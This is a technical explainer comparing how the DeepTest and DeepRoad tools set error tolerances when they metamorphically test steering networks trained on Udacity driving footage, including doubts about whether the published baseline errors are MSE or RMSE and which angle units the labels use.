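# Error tolerances in the DeepTest and DeepRoad steering tests

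## How DeepTest and DeepRoad test a steering network

DeepTest and DeepRoad are software tools for testing neural networks that steer a car from camera images. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) built DeepTest and presented it at a software engineering conference in May 2018. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues presented DeepRoad that September, partly because they found DeepTest's images unrealistic.

Both tools start from a seed image, a frame that a car's camera recorded on a real road. The tool alters the frame in a way that shouldn't change how a driver steers, such as adding fog, putting snow on the ground, or simulating a slight camera tilt. It then runs the network on this transformed image and checks the steering angle. If the angle is off by more than some tolerance, the tool counts a violation, which the papers call an erroneous or inconsistent behavior. This is an open-loop test because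 the tools score predictions on recorded frames and no car moves. In a closed-loop test, the network would drive and the tester would watch where the car went.

### The networks and the Udacity data

A steering network is a function that takes a picture, as an array of pixel values, and returns a steering angle. Each layer of the network consists of neurons, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of values from the layer before and passes it through a nonlinear function. The last layer gives the angle. Engineers train the network rather than writing rules about lanes or curbs. They run it on a recorded frame, compare its angle with the human driver's, adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat this over many thousands of frames. In 2016, NVIDIA showed with a nine-layer network named DAVE-2 that a single front camera could be enough for steering, and many later designs borrowed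 from DAVE-2.

All the networks in the DeepTest and DeepRoad papers come from a public contest. Udacity, an online school, released road footage and invited teams to predict the steering angle from the images alone; this was its Challenge 2. Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, count 101,397 training frames and 5,615 test frames. Each frame carries a human label, the steering angle of the human driver at that moment. (Zhang and colleagues list only 33,805 training frames, almost exactly a third, presumably because they count one of the car's three cameras.)

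The training frames come from only five drives, totaling about 28 minutes. Du and colleagues describe direct sunlight, a two-lane road with very tight turns, and stretches of divided highway. Zhang and colleagues classify all the Udacity footage they used as "sunshine". The drives include no snow, which is a good reason to ask how a network trained only on them would steer in it.

### Mean squared error

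To say how good such a network is, one needs a single number for the gap between its predictions and the human labels. The usual choice is the mean squared error, or MSE: take the gap on each frame, square it, and average the squares. In the notation of the DeepTest paper,

$$MSE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_i)^2$$

where $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human label for frame $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the network's prediction. (The hat sits on the label here, whereas most textbooks put it on the prediction.) Here is a made-up example with three frames, counting left turns as positive.

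| Frame | Human label | Prediction | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1° | 1° | 1 |
| 2 | 5° | 3° | 2° | 4 |
| 3 | −10° | −6° | 4° | 16 |

The squares add up to 21, so the MSE is 7. Frame 3 contributes 16 of the 21 because squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The MSE is in squared degrees, which is an awkward unit. Its square root, the root mean squared error (RMSE), is about 2.6 degrees and can be read as a typical gap.

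DeepTest, however, gives the car's largest steering angle as 25 degrees either way and divides every angle by 25, so that predictions fall between −1 and 1. On that scale, the RMSE in the example is about 0.106 and the MSE is about 0.011. The two measures are easy to confuse when the numbers are this small, and there is some reason to think this happened.

Udacity scored its contest by RMSE. Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, give final scores of 0.0512 for the winner and 0.056 for the runner-up, a model named Rambo. Tian and colleagues list a "reported MSE" of 0.06 for Rambo. That looks like the contest's RMSE, rounded and mislabeled, because an RMSE of 0.056 corresponds to an MSE of only about 0.003. Du and colleagues provide further evidence for this reading. One of their own networks, which trained badly, had an RMSE of 0.19 on held-out frames, or an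 MSE of about 0.036, and they judged it not much better than always predicting zero. If the scales match, a true MSE of 0.06 would make the second-best entry in the contest worse than always predicting zero.

These measurements used different frames, so the comparison isn't proof. But Tian and colleagues also measured the three models themselves and got 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10, close enough to the contest figures that both columns may confuse RMSE with MSE. This matters because DeepTest's tolerance grows with the model's baseline error on the seed images. On DeepTest's scale, a value of 0.06 means a typical error of 1.5 degrees if it is an RMSE, but about 6 degrees if it is an MSE.

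### Testing without an answer key

An ordinary software test has an input and a known correct output. The "oracle problem" arises when testers have no way to tell whether an output is correct, and it is severe for steering networks. A full specification would have to give the right steering angle for every possible view of every road. Tian and colleagues point out that this amounts to rebuilding the logic of a human driver.

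The human labels apply only to the frames as the camera recorded them. A frame with added fog has no label, because nobody drove down that road in that fog. One can assume that the old label still applies, which seems fair for light fog because the road still bends in the same place. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees makes it much less clear what the correct steering angle would be, or whether there is one.

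Metamorphic testing can find bugs even when the tester doesn't know the correct outputs. Suppose a tester has to check a program that computes sines, without a table of correct values. The tester may not know the sine of 1.3, but does know that sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x. So the program should return the same value for 1.3 as for π − 1.3 (about 1.84). If the two outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong. A rule like this, about how the outputs on two related inputs should relate, is called a metamorphic relation.

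The outputs don't have to be equal. Zhang and colleagues give sin(−x) = −sin(x) as one of their examples, where flipping the sign of the input should flip the sign of the output. Their general form is

$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))$$

where $p$ is the program, $i$ an input, $f_I$ the change to the input and $f_O$ the change one expects in the output. For steering, $f_I$ might add snow to a picture, and $f_O$ would leave the angle alone. (Mirroring the picture left to right would be the analogue of the minus sign, since the car should then steer the opposite way. Neither tool uses that one.)

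A relation like this detects only inconsistent outputs, so a program that is consistently wrong can still pass. For example, a sine program that always returned 0 would satisfy sin(x) = sin(π − x). Likewise, a network that always steered straight ahead would give the same angle in sun and in snow.

### How DeepTest makes its images

DeepTest used seven simple transformations. Changing the brightness adds a constant to every pixel, and changing the contrast multiplies every pixel by a constant. Translation, scaling, shear and rotation move the pixels around to imitate a camera that sits or points differently. Blurring mixes each pixel with its neighbors. Each transformation had ten settings. Rotation, for example, ran from 3 to 30 degrees in steps of 3. One experiment applied each transformation at each of its ten settings to 1,000 seed images, which gave 70,000 transformed images.

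DeepTest made rain and fog separately, by stacking Photoshop filters. It also used a search to combine transformations, since trying every combination would take far too long. The search relies on *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons whose output goes above a set level on at least one test image. The hope is that an image that activates new neurons tests a part of the network that earlier images did not, much as a tester of ordinary software tries to run every line of the code.

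The search takes a seed image, picks two transformations with random settings, and applies both. If the result raises the coverage, the search keeps the new image, adds it to the images to be altered further, and saves the two transformations to try again soon. After a set number of failures, it moves on to another image. From 100 seed images, the search produced 254 new images for one part of the Chauffeur model, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo.

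Those are the three models that DeepTest covers, and they came third, sixth and second in the contest. They work rather differently:

- Rambo merges the outputs of three networks, and its input is the *difference* between consecutive frames.
- Chauffeur uses one network to extract features from each frame and a second, with a form of memory, to predict the angle from the features of the previous 100 frames.
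- Epoch is a single network that looks at one frame at a time. Its trained weights weren't public, so Tian and colleagues trained a copy from the team's instructions.

The metamorphic relation is that the steering angle shouldn't change much when the light or weather changes, or when the image is blurred or slightly shifted or rotated. A 30-degree rotation isn't slight, so DeepTest adds a second threshold to screen out transformations that disturb the predictions too much overall.

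### How DeepRoad makes its images

Zhang and colleagues objected that DeepTest's images are unrealistic. Real fog thickens with distance, but DeepTest's fog covers the whole scene like smoke. Its rain is a set of lines drawn on a dry-looking road, although real rain wets the windshield and blurs the view. Shifting a frame sideways leaves an empty strip along the edge that no camera would record. If a network gives a strange steering angle for such an image, it's hard to tell whether the network or the image is at fault.

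DeepRoad instead repaints the scene with another neural network, using UNIT, an existing method for translating images from one style into another. UNIT needs only large sets of sunny and snowy pictures. They don't have to come in matching pairs, which is essential because nobody has the same frame of the same road in sun and in snow with every car in the same place.

DeepRoad uses one encoder to compress sunny pictures into a list of numbers and a second encoder to do the same for snowy pictures. Training pushes the two towards a common code, in which the same road would get the same numbers whatever the weather. Two generators turn the code back into a picture, one in each style. To make a sunny frame snowy, DeepRoad runs it through the sunny encoder and then the snowy generator.

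Training has three goals. An image that is encoded and then decoded in its own style should come back unchanged. The discriminator, another network that learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, should classify the generated images as real. Finally, an image converted from sunny to snowy and back to sunny should match the original, which discourages the generator from replacing the road with an unrelated snowy scene.

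For the bad weather, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames of heavy snow and 1,000 of hard rain from YouTube videos, and manually removed the rainy frames that showed windshield wipers. They applied the method to two sunny Udacity recordings of 15,212 and 5,614 frames. The results look more like weather than DeepTest's do, but Zhang and colleagues admit that nobody controls what the generator produces, and that a tree or a car may go missing. If a car just ahead disappears, the snowy image no longer shows quite the same scene.

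DeepRoad tests the models Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman. Chauffeur is the only one that DeepTest also tests. Autumn computes the optical flow, which is how things move across the picture from one frame to the next, and feeds it to its network. The details of Rwightman aren't public, but the test needs only its outputs.

### Why the rule needs a tolerance

Even the sine example needs a small tolerance. A computer stores π to a limited number of digits, so a correct program may return values for 1.3 and π − 1.3 that differ in the last digit.

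The allowance has to be far larger for steering, because the network outputs a continuous number and almost any change to the pixels will move it a little. If a network outputs 4 degrees on a clear frame and 4.3 degrees once there is light fog, a rule of exact equality would count that as a violation, along with nearly every other transformed image, which makes the count useless. The violation would also be a false alarm, since a car can follow the same lane at either angle. Tian and colleagues write that there is usually "no single correct steering angle for a given image". Human labels vary too, because drivers wander a little within their lane, and a different driver would have left a slightly different label on the same frame.

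Zhang and colleagues have the same difficulty. Their formula requires the two predictions to be equal, but they introduce it by saying the predictions need only be "approximately the same".

So both tools need a tolerance, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that a tight one produces many false alarms while a loose one misses real errors. With a tolerance of 20 degrees, the network in the example could change its prediction from 4 degrees to 20 when fog is added and still pass. The idea of a metamorphic relation doesn't determine what the tolerance should be. Tian and colleagues based the limit on how far a model's predictions already differ from the human labels on unaltered frames, and Zhang and colleagues chose fixed limits, in degrees, on the difference between the two predictions.

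## DeepTest's rule: distance from the human label, scaled by the model's own error

DeepTest sets its tolerance by how well a model already steers. Tian and colleagues write the rule, which is Equation 2 in their paper, as

$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \, MSE_{orig}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}_i$ is the human label for seed image $i$, $\theta_{ti}$ is the model's prediction after transformation $t$, and $MSE_{orig}$ is the baseline error. The tester chooses the multiplier λ. A transformed image that breaks the inequality counts as a violation, but for simple transformations DeepTest also requires the transformation to pass the filter limit.

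The three-frame example above had an MSE of 7 square degrees. With λ = 5, the squared gap may be as large as 35, so the prediction may miss the label by up to 5.9 degrees. The driver's angle on frame 3 was −10 degrees, so the prediction on a foggy copy of that frame must lie between −15.9 and −4.1 degrees. A prediction of −3 degrees, for example, would be a violation.

The model predicted −6 degrees for the clear version of frame 3. That prediction affects the check's result only through the average on the right-hand side, whereas DeepRoad compares the new prediction with the old one.

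Squaring the gap also removes its sign, so it doesn't matter whether left or right counts as positive. This helps because Tian and colleagues at one point describe both negative and positive angles as left turns.

### The tolerance in degrees

Taking the square root of both sides turns the rule into a limit on the angle itself:

$$|\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti}| \le \sqrt{\lambda \, MSE_{orig}}$$

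The tolerance grows with the square root of λ, so quadrupling λ doubles the tolerance, and raising λ from 1 to 10 makes it about 3.2 times as wide. At λ = 5, the tolerance is about 2.2 times the model's root mean squared error, not five times.

If one takes the three measured baseline errors and the 25-degree scale at face value, the tolerance on either side of the human label is:

| λ | Rambo (0.05) | Chauffeur (0.06) | Epoch (0.10) |
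|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6° | 6.1° | 7.9° |
| 2 | 7.9° | 8.7° | 11.2° |
| 5 | 12.5° | 13.7° | 17.7° |
| 10 | 17.7° | 19.4° | 25.0° |

For example, the tolerance for Chauffeur with λ = 5 is √(5 × 0.06) × 25 ≈ 13.7 degrees. The λ = 5 row matters most because Tian and colleagues use that value when they break their results down by model.

A less accurate model gets a wider tolerance, whether or not its own error is a fair basis for setting one. Suppose the road is straight, the human label is 0, and all three models respond to added rain by steering 15 degrees to the left. With λ = 5, Rambo and Chauffeur violate the rule, but Epoch passes.

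With λ = 10, Epoch's tolerance reaches 25 degrees, the furthest the car can steer in either direction. On a straight road, any angle the car can steer would therefore pass. If the driver had steered 10 degrees to the right, Epoch would have to predict more than 15 degrees to the left before DeepTest counted a violation.

These are very loose limits for a safety test. A car with a 2.8-meter wheelbase drives in a circle with a radius of about 11.5 meters when its front wheels are held at 13.7 degrees. On a straight road, it would soon leave its lane. Either DeepTest at λ = 5 flags only very large errors, or something is wrong with the numbers used to compute the table. There is evidence for the second explanation in both the baseline errors and the 25-degree scale.

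### What λ means statistically

The multiplier, λ, has a meaning that doesn't depend on degrees. If a model's errors on unaltered frames follow a normal distribution, and misses to the left and right cancel out on average, then the MSE is the variance of the errors and its square root is their standard deviation, σ. An image fails when its error is larger than √λ × σ.

With λ = 5, the threshold is 2.24 sigma. If the model's errors are normally distributed, it would fail on about 2.5% of the *unaltered* images, so a transformation that had no effect on its predictions would still produce violations at this rate. With λ = 1, the rate would be about 32%.

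Real errors needn't be normal, but there is a ceiling that holds for any distribution. It comes from Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory, and the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that the baseline error is an average over $n$ frames and that $k$ of those frames fail. Each failing frame has a squared error greater than $\lambda \, MSE_{orig}$, so together they contribute more than $k \lambda \, MSE_{orig}$ to the sum of squared errors. But the whole sum is $n \, MSE_{orig}$, by the definition of an average, and no frame can contribute a negative amount. Hence

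$$k \lambda \, MSE_{orig} < n \, MSE_{orig}, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{k}{n} < \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

With λ = 5, fewer than 20% of the unaltered frames can fail, however large the model's errors are. The failure rate can approach 20% only if the errors are very uneven, for instance if the model's predictions miss the label by just over the tolerance on 19 frames in 100 and match it exactly on the other 81.

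The true figure for a steering network probably lies between the normal figure and the ceiling, because steering data have heavy tails. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, by Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, describes the distribution of labels in the same Udacity footage. The labels have a standard deviation of 0.27, and 70% of them lie within 0.15 of zero. A normal distribution with that spread would have only about 42% there. The label farthest from zero, −2.05, is more than seven standard deviations out, which would almost never happen with normal data.

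Those are labels and λ concerns errors, but the distributions of labels and errors are likely to have a similar shape if models make their biggest mistakes in the sharpest turns. Oinar and Kim saw something like this when DAVE-2 handled extreme angles less well than their own network. The table below adds the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, to show roughly how much the shape matters.

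| λ | Tolerance in σ | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Ceiling for any errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 31.7% | 24.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.41 | 15.7% | 13.5% | 50% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 2.5% | 4.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 0.16% | 1.1% | 10% |

The percentages are the shares of unaltered frames that would fail. Heavy tails matter little when λ is small, but at λ = 10 they make a failure about seven times as likely. If the failures do cluster in sharp turns, then sharp turns are also where DeepTest is most likely to attribute the model's existing errors to a transformation.

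The ceiling applies only to the frames that went into the average. Nothing limits the share of transformed images that can fail, and a strange enough transformation could make all of them fail.

### Where the baseline error comes from

Tian and colleagues define the model's own error, $MSE_{orig}$, over the original images that they later transform, not over the training data. They report the errors of 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10 for a recording named HMB_3, which the paper's public code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, lists as a test dataset. Epoch is the only model they trained themselves, and they trained it on a different Udacity dataset, CH2_002.

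The paper mentions only HMB_3, but the evaluation scripts average over both HMB_3 and a second recording, CH2_001, which was the contest's final test data. Both recordings are test footage, so this difference doesn't affect the main point.

The choice has a large effect on the tolerance because networks usually fit their training data much better than new data. Of the networks that Du and colleagues trained on the Udacity footage, the best had an RMSE of 0.021 on the training frames and 0.071 on the test frames, and another had 0.054 and 0.112. If DeepTest had used training errors, the tolerance would have been less than a third as wide for the first network and about half as wide for the second. It would have been almost zero for a network that had memorized its training frames.

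Even a baseline computed from test footage may not match the model's error on the frames that DeepTest transforms. In the released code for Chauffeur, the guided search takes its 100 seed images from one stretch of HMB_3, using every tenth frame from about frame 2,100 onwards. At roughly 20 frames per second, this is about 50 seconds of driving. If the road in that stretch is unusually straight or winding, the model's error there could be well below or above the average that sets the tolerance.

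### Mean squared error or its root

The table of degrees treats 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10 as mean squared errors, but they probably aren't. The contest scores already gave some reason to doubt that they were.

The released code makes the case much stronger. ARiSE-Lab provides three scripts, one per model, for measuring accuracy on the test footage. Each has a function named `calc_rmse`, which averages the squared gaps over all frames and takes the square root. The script then stores the result in a variable named `mse` and prints it after the word "mse". Anyone who copied that output into a paper would report an RMSE as an MSE.

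The comparison with always predicting zero supports the same conclusion. Du and colleagues report that this baseline has an RMSE of 0.2076 on the contest's test set. That is an MSE of about 0.043, which is smaller than all three of DeepTest's figures.

The comparison depends on how much turning the footage contains. On the training drives, which have more, predicting zero gives an RMSE of 0.2716, or an MSE of about 0.074. If HMB_3 had as much turning, only Epoch would do worse than never steering. Rambo, with an MSE of 0.05, and Chauffeur, with 0.06, would do slightly better, which would still be a poor result for networks that came second and third.

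Chernikova and colleagues trained their own Epoch network on the Udacity training footage and got an MSE of 0.03, but this doesn't settle whether the 0.10 that Tian and colleagues give for Epoch is an MSE or an RMSE. Their result is about a third of 0.10 if that figure is an MSE, but three times the MSE of 0.01 that an RMSE of 0.10 would imply.

The paper's baseline errors are probably square roots of the MSE. This is uncertain because the formula in the paper is clearly for the MSE itself, and the released scripts may not be the ones that produced the published numbers.

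Even if the printed figures are root-mean-square errors, the tolerance may be as wide as the table suggests, depending on which number DeepTest used on the right-hand side of Equation 2. If it used the true MSE, Chauffeur's tolerance at λ = 5 is √5 × 0.06, or 0.134, which is about 3.4 degrees on the paper's scale. If it used the printed value of 0.06 in place of the MSE, the tolerance is √(5 × 0.06), or 0.548, which is still 13.7 degrees.

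| What the baseline figures are | What the rule used | Rambo, λ = 5 | Chauffeur, λ = 5 | Epoch, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared errors | The figures as given | 12.5° | 13.7° | 17.7° |
| Roots | The true MSE, from squaring the figures | 2.8° | 3.4° | 5.6° |
| Roots | The figures as given | 12.5° | 13.7° | 17.7° |

The code that applied the rule would settle this. ARiSE-Lab's instructions point to a folder named `metamorphictesting`, but a 2025 copy of the repository lists no files in that folder.

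The last row of the table would also change what λ means. Chauffeur's true MSE would be 0.06 squared, or 0.0036, and the limit of 0.30 on the squared gap would be about 83 times that. The supposed 2.24-sigma test would be a 9-sigma test, and by Markov's inequality, fewer than 1.2% of the unaltered frames could fail it. DeepTest would then rarely count an error that the model already made on the seed image, but it would also miss almost all steering errors except very large ones.

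Tian and colleagues report an MSE of 0.41 for the images that violated the rule and 0.035 for their seed images. An MSE of 0.41 corresponds to a typical miss of 0.64, or 16 degrees on the paper's scale. That fits a wide tolerance, since under the first and third rows, a violation at λ = 5 requires a squared gap of at least 0.25 for Rambo, 0.30 for Chauffeur and 0.50 for Epoch. But misses of 16 degrees would also violate a narrow tolerance, and Tian and colleagues don't give the λ for this comparison. The 0.41 might also be the root of an MSE rather than the MSE itself. So for Chauffeur at λ = 5, both 3.4 and 13.7 degrees remain possible on the paper's scale.

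### Degrees or radians

The 25-degree scale is also doubtful. Tian and colleagues define the steering angle as the angle between the car's direction and that of its front wheels.

The released code, however, doesn't divide the labels by 25 when it prepares them. A script reads a field named `steering_wheel_angle` from the HMB_3 recording and copies its value unchanged into the human label file. The evaluation scripts compare the models' predictions directly with those values.

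Udacity may have already divided the angles by 25 before releasing the recordings, which is how Chernikova and colleagues describe the data. But the scaled labels they list don't fit that description, because they run from −2.05 to 1.9, well outside the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying them by 25 would give steering angles of up to 51 degrees, about twice the maximum that Tian and colleagues state.

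Their data seem to be on the same scale as the contest scores. Chernikova and colleagues find a standard deviation of 0.27 around a mean of almost zero, and Du and colleagues get an RMSE of 0.2716 on the training frames when they always predict zero. These two measures are nearly equal when the mean is near zero.

The field more likely gives the angle of the steering wheel itself, in radians. HMB_3 is a recording made in the format of ROS, the Robot Operating System, which many robots and test cars use to pass data between their parts. *SteeringReport*, a ROS message format for this kind of vehicle data, has a field with the same name, measured in radians. This is only suggestive, because the Udacity car may have used a different version of the message. Still, 2.05 radians is about 117 degrees, or a third of a full turn of the wheel, which is ordinary for a tight bend.

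Du and colleagues instead describe each label as one divided by the turning radius in meters. This can't be right for these numbers, because a typical label of 0.27 would mean a turning radius of under 4 meters. That is tighter than an ordinary car can manage, and the footage includes long stretches of highway.

The same sort of check counts against the 25-degree scale. According to Chernikova and colleagues, about 30% of the labels are larger than 0.15 in magnitude. On the paper's scale, 0.15 is 3.75 degrees at the front wheels, which would put a car with 2.8 meters between its axles on a curve with a radius of about 43 meters. It's hard to believe that the car spent 30% of its time in turns at least that tight. If the labels are radians at the steering wheel, 0.15 is 8.6 degrees. Assuming that the steering wheel turns about 15 degrees for each degree at the front wheels, which is typical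 of passenger cars, the curve would have a radius of about 280 meters, which is much more plausible for a mixture of winding road and highway.

If radians are right, then every tolerance in degrees needs replacing. For Chauffeur with λ = 5:

| Squared limit in the rule | Paper's scale, front wheels | Radians, steering wheel | Radians, front wheels at 15 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 0.06 | 13.7° | 31.4° | 2.1° |
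| 5 × 0.06² | 3.4° | 7.7° | 0.5° |

The largest tolerance at the front wheels is more than 25 times the smallest. A half-degree limit would catch small wobbles within a lane, while a 13.7-degree limit would allow errors that put the car off the road. Only the figures on the paper's scale follow from what Tian and colleagues wrote, and they hold only if that scale is right. The statistical meaning of λ doesn't depend on the scale, because a change of units multiplies both sides of Equation 2 by the same factor.

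## DeepRoad's rule: a fixed number of degrees between two predictions

DeepRoad applies the same tolerance to every model, however accurate the model is. It runs the network on a seed image and on the snowy or rainy version of that image, and counts a violation if the two steering angles differ by more than the degree bound, ε. (DeepTest also uses the letter ε, for its filter limit, but the two thresholds are unrelated.) Zhang and colleagues write a model's total as

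$$IB(DNN, I) = \sum_{i \in I} f\big(|DNN(i) - DNN(\tau(i))| > \epsilon\big)$$

IB stands for "inconsistent behaviors", $I$ is the set of seed images, and $\tau$ is the generator that adds the weather. The function $f$ is 1 when its condition is true and 0 when it's false, so the formula counts the images whose two predictions differ by more than the bound. With a bound of 10 degrees, a network that steers 4 degrees on the sunny frame may steer anywhere from −6 to 14 degrees on the snowy one.

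In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues describe this tolerance as "similar with prior work" and cite DeepTest, but the published paper omits the comparison. Both tools relax strict equality, but DeepRoad's formula contains neither a human label nor a mean squared error.

In the earlier example, three models steered 15 degrees to the left in the rain on a straight road, and only Epoch passed DeepTest's rule, because its tolerance was wider. If all three had steered straight ahead in the sun, DeepRoad would count a violation for each of them with a limit of 10 degrees and for none with a limit of 20.

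### How wide the bounds are

Zhang and colleagues report their counts at bounds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. The preprint refers to a "safe zone" for small changes in the angle, but they do not calculate its width in either version of the paper.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), which tries to predict when a self-driving car is about to crash or leave the road, points out that it's difficult to decide in advance how large a steering difference counts as an error. The right limit also depends on the car's speed, which a fixed number of degrees doesn't take into account. The same steering error takes a car out of its lane much sooner on a fast highway than in a slow turn.

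These limits look wide. A bound of 10 degrees is about what DeepTest would allow Chauffeur with λ = 2.7, and 20 degrees is more than it would allow with λ = 10. The 40-degree bound is larger than a change from straight ahead to the car's maximum of 25 degrees.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they converted the models' outputs to degrees, so it isn't clear what a degree means here. Haq and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested Autumn and Chauffeur on the same footage and used DeepTest's 25-degree scale. In a footnote, they say that the scale follows Tian and colleagues' interpretation of the data, and that they couldn't find the unit stated anywhere else. The same footnote is in their earlier paper, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019). So later use of the 25-degree scale isn't independent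 evidence for it.

On that scale, a 10-degree bound allows the output to change by 0.4. If the outputs are in fact radians at the steering wheel, and Zhang and colleagues converted them that way, the same bound allows a change of only about 0.17. With a steering ratio of 15 to 1, the four bounds would then be about 0.7, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.7 degrees at the front wheels, which are much more sensible limits.

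### Two cases where the rules disagree

The two cases below are made up. Both use DeepTest's scale and take its λ = 5 tolerance for Chauffeur at face value, as 0.548, or 13.7 degrees. In both, the human driver steered straight ahead.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Human label | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction on the seed image | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Prediction on the transformed image | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| New prediction's distance from the label | 0.56 (14°) | 0.50 (12.5°) |
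| Change between the two predictions | 0.06 (1.5°) | 1.00 (25°) |
| DeepTest, λ = 5 | Violation | Pass |
| DeepRoad, 10-degree bound | Pass | Violation |

In case A, the network's steering was already off by 12.5 degrees on the clear frame, just inside DeepTest's tolerance. Adding the weather increased the error by 1.5 degrees, enough to exceed that tolerance, so DeepTest counts a violation even though the weather had almost no effect on the output. DeepRoad counts no violation, because 1.5 degrees is well under its 10-degree limit.

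In case B, the weather changed the prediction from a fairly hard turn in one direction to an equally hard turn in the other. Both predictions are 12.5 degrees from the label, so DeepTest passes the image. The predictions are 25 degrees apart, so DeepRoad counts a violation with a tolerance of 10 or 20 degrees, but not with 30 or 40.

It's possible to say exactly how much room there is for such disagreements. Let $e$ be the distance between the seed prediction and the human label, $d$ the change between the two predictions, and $T$ DeepTest's tolerance. The new prediction can't be farther from the label than $d + e$, which happens when the output moves directly away from the label. If it moves towards the label and past it, the new distance is $d - e$. Therefore

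- DeepTest must pass the image if $d \le T - e$.
- DeepTest must count a violation if $d > T + e$.

For changes between these two limits, the result depends on which direction the output moved. In both cases above, $e$ is 0.50, so the limits are 0.048 and 1.048, or 1.2 and 26.2 degrees. In case A, the change is just above the lower limit and the output moves away from the label, while in case B, the change is just below the upper limit and the output moves past the label to the other side.

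If the seed prediction matches the label exactly, then $e = 0$ and the two rules are identical when DeepRoad's degree bound equals $T$. How often they give different results therefore depends largely on the model's accuracy on unaltered frames, which is uncertain for Chauffeur because its published error of 0.06 could be a root mean squared error or a mean squared error. Suppose DeepRoad used a bound of 13.7 degrees, to match DeepTest. If 0.06 is a root mean squared error, a typical seed error is 1.5 degrees, and the rules could differ only when the prediction changes by between 12.2 and 15.2 degrees. If it is a mean squared error, a typical seed error is 6.1 degrees, and the range is 7.6 to 19.8 degrees. Cases A and B require an unusually bad seed prediction either way, but milder versions of them might not be rare if 0.06 is a mean squared error.

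### Which rule needs labels

DeepTest needs a human label for every seed image, both to check the new prediction and to compute the baseline error. DeepRoad needs no labels, so it could run on any dashcam video whose images the network accepts, even if the car didn't record its steering.

Of the two rules, only DeepRoad's is a metamorphic relation in the strict sense, because it compares the program's outputs on two related inputs. DeepTest starts from such a relation, which requires identical predictions for the seed image and the transformed image. It then relaxes this relation into Equation 2 and calls the result a new metamorphic relation. But Equation 2 compares a single output with a known answer, which makes it closer to an ordinary accuracy test. The part that comes from metamorphic testing is the assumption that the answer stays the same when the image changes.

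DeepTest's rule has an advantage when a network is consistently wrong. If the human driver steered 20 degrees into a sharp bend and the network predicts 0 in both sun and snow, DeepRoad passes it at every bound, but DeepTest, with its tolerance of 13.7 degrees, counts a violation. The snow did not cause the error, though, so a tester who wanted to know how snow affects the network would draw the wrong conclusion from DeepTest's count.

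I would be a mistake, then, to read the two tools' totals as measurements of the same thing.

### The counts at each bound

Zhang and colleagues give the following numbers of violations.

| Weather | Model | 10° | 20° | 30° | 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
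| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

An image that breaks the 40-degree bound also breaks the three narrower ones, so the counts in a row never rise as the bound widens. Widening the bound from 10 to 40 degrees removes about 87% of Chauffeur's violations in snow and exactly 90% in rain. It removes 96% of Rwightman's violations in snow and all of them in rain.

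The order of the models is the same at every bound and in both kinds of weather, with Autumn worst and Rwightman best. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that DeepRoad can measure how robust different models are. The gaps between models, however, vary widely with the bound. In rain, Chauffeur has only 8% more violations than Rwightman at 10 degrees, but about four times as many at 30. Rwightman itself has about twice as many violations in rain as in snow at 10 degrees, but more in snow at the other three bounds.

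Autumn also accounts for most of the violations across all six rows, with 72% of the 23,453 at 10 degrees and 95% of the 16,256 at 40 degrees. Without Autumn, the total falls from 6,539 at 10 degrees to 738 at 40, so the paper's claim to have found "thousands" of inconsistent behaviors depends on either including Autumn or using one of the tighter bounds.

Turning the counts into rates is harder, because Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of images behind each row. They describe transforming the whole dataset, and their two sunny recordings contain 20,826 frames in total. If every row covers all of these, Chauffeur's violation rate at 10 degrees is 23% in snow and 3.4% in rain. The snow rows must include frames from the longer recording, since one count, 11,635, exceeds the 5,614 frames in the shorter one. The rain rows may cover only the shorter recording. Autumn's 5,279 violations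 in rain would be 94% of its frames, which suggests this possibility, and Chauffeur's rate in rain would then be 12.6%. Comparing models within one kind of weather is therefore safer than comparing rain with snow.

### Why Autumn's counts barely fall

Subtracting neighboring columns shows how far the predictions moved.

| Weather | Model | 10–20° | 20–30° | 30–40° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
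| Snow | Autumn | 33 | 214 | 1,149 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 2,734 | 1,012 | 440 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 219 | 70 | 31 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 535 | 81 | 23 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 564 | 69 | 23 | 0 |

Most of Chauffeur's and Rwightman's violations are between 10 and 20 degrees, and larger changes are generally rarer, as one would expect if the models' predictions drift as the picture gets worse. In rain, by contrast, Autumn's prediction changed by more than 40 degrees on 5,279 images and by between 10 and 40 degrees on none. Its outputs there seem to be unrelated to the road.

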